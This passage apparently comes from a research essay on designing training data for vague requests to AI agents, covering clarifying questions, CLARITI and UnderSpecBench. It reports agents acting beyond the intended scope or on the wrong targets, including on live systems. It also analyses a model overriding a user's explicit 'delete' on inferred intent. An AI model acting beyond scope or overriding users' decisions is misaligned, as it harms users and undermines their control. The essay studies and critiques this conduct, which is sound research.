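| Vague, with opposite evidence | The same request, after a complaint about files nobody has opened since last year | Archive the unopened drafts |
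| Vague, without evidence | The same request and a simulated user who can answer questions | Ask what "old" means if a wrong guess would be costly; otherwise state an assumption and act |
| Clear twin | "Archive the replaced drafts in Marketing" | Archive them without asking |
| Long and vague | Several chatty sentences that still say only "the old drafts" | Use evidence if there is any; otherwise weigh the cost of a wrong guess |
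| Held-out variant | "Archive the replaced drafts", with drafts in several folders | Find out which folder the user means |

The two versions with evidence use the same words but have different right answers, so a fixed default fails on one of them. Pitis and colleagues built their preference data in the same way. The clear twin is about as short as the vague request, so a model can't tell them apart by length. Clear requests that look vague are worth the effort, because He and colleagues' model got much worse at recognising clear questions when they removed such examples from its training data. The overall mix of examples also matters, as the rebalancing in IntentRL showed.

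The held-out variant leaves out the folder instead of the rule for choosing drafts, which the training versions left out. It tests transfer to a new kind of missing information only if no training request leaves out the folder, so the developer has to exclude data that would probably have helped.

A thousand copies of this example with different file names would still contain only two hidden goals. Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments suggest that adding requests without adding goals can make transfer worse. It is probably better to add new goals, such as archiving by client, author or project status, even though each one needs new files and new evidence.

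### Choosing which details to withhold

Some missing details matter far more than others. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured this for software bug reports. They sorted the information in 500 reports into six kinds, including error messages, expected behaviour and software versions, and had GPT-5 rewrite the reports with some kinds missing. A coding agent succeeded 23.7% of the time on 700 of the rewritten reports, compared with 43.8% on the full versions.

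The researchers then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to predictions of the agent's success. Error information contributed most (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098) and expected behaviour (0.057). The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is only suggestive.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the information people most often leave out isn't the information that matters most. According to the paper's text, expected behaviour was missing from 65% of badly underspecified reports and error information from 33%, but the paper's table reverses these figures. If the table is right, the information people most often omit is also the most important, and the argument largely fails.

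They used the estimates to train CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes questions for the coding agent to put to a simulated user. After SFT, they used RL with four equally weighted rewards:

$$r=\tfrac14\left(r_{\text{not redundant}}+r_{\text{diverse}}+r_{\text{answerable}}+r_{\text{relevant}}\right)$$

The first reward is the share of questions that the report hadn't already answered. The second penalises generic or repeated questions. A question counts as answerable if the full report contains the answer. A user can usually answer "Which Python version?" but not "What is the middleware execution order?" The relevance reward is higher for questions about the kinds of information that contributed most to success.

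| Source of the questions | Tasks solved (%) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4 | 0 |
| CLARITI, SFT only | 24.2 | 1.5 |
| CLARITI, no answerability reward | 24.4 | 2.5 |
| CLARITI, no relevance reward | 32.0 | 2.2 |
| CLARITI, all rewards | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| No questions, full report | 41.6 | 0 |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by three of the 250 test tasks, so the two are about equally good. CLARITI needed 41% fewer questions, which is the more useful result. It recovered three-quarters of the success the agent lost when information was missing, and the test reports came from different software projects than the training reports.

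Removing the answerability reward eliminated most of the gain, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions actively harm the agent. This explanation is doubtful because about 34% of the questions were answerable without that reward, the same share as for GPT-5 nano, yet the agent solved 29.6% of tasks with GPT-5 nano's questions. The answerability reward seems to help, but perhaps for another reason.

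The study supports withholding details that change the result and that a user could supply. Finding those details takes hundreds of agent runs, and a different agent might need different details. If a dataset withholds only important details, a model could learn to ask about every gap. CLARITI's test doesn't address this risk, since every report was incomplete. Pu and colleagues aimed for 30% of the gaps in their office tasks to be benign, and a training set probably needs some benign gaps too.

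### Making the answer depend on the request

A model can ignore a request if the same answer would suit almost any request about the same material. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, propose a way to find such examples. For an instruction *I*, an input *X* and an answer *Y*, a language model first writes *K* other instructions that someone might plausibly give about *X*, without seeing *Y*. The score is

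$$\text{TSS}=\log\frac{p(Y\mid I,X)}{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(Y\mid I_k,X)}$$

If the answer has a probability of 0.6 under the real instruction and averages 0.05 under the alternatives, the score is ln(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5. If it averages 0.5 under the alternatives, the score is only about 0.18, and the example teaches little about following instructions.

The evidence that this kind of data selection improves training is weak. When Kadasi and colleagues kept only 5% of the data, the best selection method beat a random subset in eight of nine settings. The average gain was 0.7 points on the sum of four benchmark scores, or less than 0.2 points per benchmark, and they picked the best method in each setting after seeing the results. The models had about a billion parameters, and none of the benchmarks tested intent inference.

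The score may be more useful as a check on the data. A developer could keep an underspecified request fixed and swap the evidence. Suppose a model gives "archive the replaced drafts" a probability of 0.8 after the complaint about wrong versions and 0.2 on average after other messages. The evidence then matters, and the score is ln 4, or about 1.4. If the probability is 0.8 after every message, the score is zero and the example may only reinforce a default. Nobody appears to have tested this variant. It would require scoring each answer several times, and the result would depend on the scoring model.

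Training on mismatched requests and responses may do more damage than training on weakly matched ones. In *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments*, Schröder (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on verified solutions to tasks in Vim, a text editor that users control with typed commands. Schröder also trained a control model on the same solutions, but paired each with the request from a different task. On new tasks from the same generator, the control passed 9 of about 1,200 attempts (under 1%), the untrained model passed 133 (about 11%), and the model trained on correctly paired requests passed 62.5%.

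Schröder concludes that a model trained on actions that answer some other request "learns to disregard what is asked". The control's low score fits this, but the comparison was exploratory and the control may instead have learned to take the wrong actions. Changing the request while keeping the files the same would test more directly whether it was ignoring requests. The control passed none of its 1,200 attempts on a separate set of 100 harder, hand-written tasks, but this shows little because the untrained model passed none either.

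This seems to contradict Kung and Peng's finding that incorrect examples taught a model almost as much as correct ones. But the model's gains came mostly from learning the answer format, whereas Vim tasks require a specific change to a specific file. The tasks of agents that act on files are more like the Vim tasks.

A developer is unlikely to shuffle requests on purpose, but could accidentally create a milder version of the same problem. A user might ask the model to archive "the old drafts", and the example response might archive exactly the drafts that were replaced. If nothing in the prompt supports that reading, the model learns to act on information it doesn't have. The example should show the model asking which drafts the user means, stating an assumption, or using evidence in the prompt.

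Schröder also reversed the usual order of writing tasks. A larger model specified the finished files, found commands that produced them, and wrote the request only after the solution had passed a check. Training on these tasks led to 42 passes on the hand-written tasks, while training on three times as many examples of ordinary tasks led to 22. The new tasks were also harder and the model saw each example about twice as often, so the order may not be the cause. The method's advantage for underspecified requests is that it fixes the hidden answer before anyone chooses the wording. It works only where a program can check the result, and 304 of the 771 proposed pairs of starting and finished files never became tasks.

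### Varying the cost of a wrong guess

If a wrong guess always costs the same in training, a model has no reason to consider the consequences before acting. Let *p* be the probability that its best guess is right, *L* the loss from a wrong guess and *c* the cost of a question that settles the matter. Asking is better when

$$(1-p)L>c,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p<1-\frac cL$$

Suppose the penalty is 1 for asking a question, 4 for archiving the wrong draft, which someone then has to move back, and 100 for permanently deleting the wrong draft. The model should ask before archiving if it is less than 75% sure that it has the right draft, and before deleting if it is less than 99% sure. A model that is 90% sure should therefore archive without asking but ask before deleting. A dataset that contains only archiving tasks would never teach a model to treat the two actions differently.

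Existing agents seem to need this training. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built UnderSpecBench from 69 software-operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each request, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. They kept the files, tools and correct outcome the same. The table compares results at the lowest and highest levels of each factor, averaged over all runs of five agent set-ups.

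| What changed | Runs in which the agent acted (%) | Actions that were correct and within scope (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The target became vaguer | 70.9 → 59.5 | 67.9 → 8.6 |
| The intended action became vaguer | 72.3 → 58.5 | 50.9 → 29.4 |
| The possible damage increased | 65.5 → 64.0 | 42.4 → 43.0 |

Depending on the set-up, agents changed the wrong thing or went beyond the intended scope in 27.0–46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Unsurprisingly, they seldom chose the right target when the request didn't identify it. The failure was that they still acted in 59.5% of those runs, and held back hardly more often when a mistake could affect a shared or live system.

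The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, so newer models may do better. Ji and colleagues also switched off the confirmation prompts that normally let a person block an action, though people may not be much of a safeguard. Their paper cites an Anthropic report that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts, which may be because most of the actions are fine or because people stop reading.

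Models do adjust how often they ask questions when a prompt says how willing the user is to be interrupted. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was a busy executive, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second, and being able to ask raised its partial-progress score by 25.6 and 16.7 points respectively. With the executive, it got about two-thirds of the benefit from less than half as many questions.

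Ji and colleagues recommend rewarding models for asking when the target or scope is underspecified and for acting when the request is complete, with extra caution for irreversible actions. They didn't train a model this way. Applied literally, their advice would also reward questions about a vague target when a wrong guess would do almost no harm, so the reward should depend on *L* as well as on how vague the request is. CIGAsk gave a fixed bonus for asking about ambiguous questions, regardless of *L*.

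Someone then has to estimate the loss for each task. Any warning of danger can also become a surface cue. If "production", the usual name for a live system, appears only in requests that call for a question, a model may learn to ask whenever it sees the word. The data therefore needs clear requests about live systems that the model should carry out without asking, and risky requests that contain no alarming words.

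Sometimes the model can discover the risk only by inspecting the system. In UnderSpecBench, agents exceeded the intended scope in 59.8% of runs on tasks involving control of deployment and traffic and in 77.2% of runs on tasks involving control of shared infrastructure, compared with 14.4–37.6% on other types of task. In the archiving example, the developer could put the risk in the folder's settings by turning automatic backups on in one version and off in another.

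### How much a model should infer

Dataset builders still have to choose which behavior to train, and that choice is partly about values. Suppose a user mentions an audit next week and later writes "Delete the old drafts in Marketing." A model could follow the instruction literally and delete them, act on the inferred purpose and archive them because auditors may want to see them, or mention the audit and ask before deleting anything.

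Following instructions literally is predictable, but it fails in cases like the one OpenAI (2025) describes, where an assistant deletes everything on a desktop. Acting on an inferred purpose saves users from spelling out every detail, but it can override what they said. Asking a clarifying question avoids both problems but interrupts the user, and people may stop paying attention to questions that come too often.

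Good inference doesn't remove the danger of overriding people. Suppose 99% of the training users who mention an audit want files archived and 1% want them deleted. Those who want archiving write "delete" by mistake 2% of the time, and those who want deletion write it 90% of the time. When a user who has mentioned an audit writes "delete", the odds that they want archiving are

$$\frac{0.99}{0.01}\times\frac{0.02}{0.90}=2.2$$

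This gives a probability of about 69% that the user wants the files archived, so a model rewarded only for matching the hidden goal should archive them despite the instruction to delete them. That model would disobey every user who wrote "delete" and meant it.

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 addresses this conflict. Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes the Spec's warning that a purely literal model is least useful in situations its users didn't anticipate. The Spec also warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". It says the model should raise consequences the user may have overlooked, but shouldn't treat a prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made. In the audit example, the model would mention the audit and let the user choose.

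Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection of the Spec covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Mowshowitz summarises the guidance as using context without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. The guidance describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

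Anthropic's constitution sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Mowshowitz describes it as emphasising character and virtue, in contrast to the Spec's rules of action. This difference could affect how a developer labels data. With a rule such as "raise the conflict, then follow the user's decision", annotators can check one response at a time. Training for good judgment probably requires them to compare whole responses and explain which is better. That is slower and may produce more disagreement.

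Under either approach, a dataset needs cases in which context fills a gap and cases in which it contradicts the request. If a user who has mentioned an audit asks for a "clean-up", the model can archive instead of deleting and say what it assumed. If the user wrote "delete", the model should mention the audit and wait for a reply. If the user writes "I know about the audit, delete them anyway", it should delete them. Without examples of this last kind, a model could learn to give context more weight than the user's explicit decision. The Spec allows such decisions because users can now override its principle on controlling side effects, a change that Mowshowitz regrets.

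A reward that checks only the final files can't teach a model to tell the user about a conflict, because a model that silently guesses right gets the same score. The developer also has to score what the model told the user, which usually requires a judge model that makes some mistakes.

The examples also have to be hard enough. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its examples have several independent reasons for the same answer, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. A dataset can have the same fault. If every conflict involves an obvious disaster, a model can learn to stop whenever it foresees one, without learning to weigh a user's words against the context. A model would learn more from closer cases, but annotators would probably disagree about them more often, as the annotators in He et al. did about questions that only looked vague.
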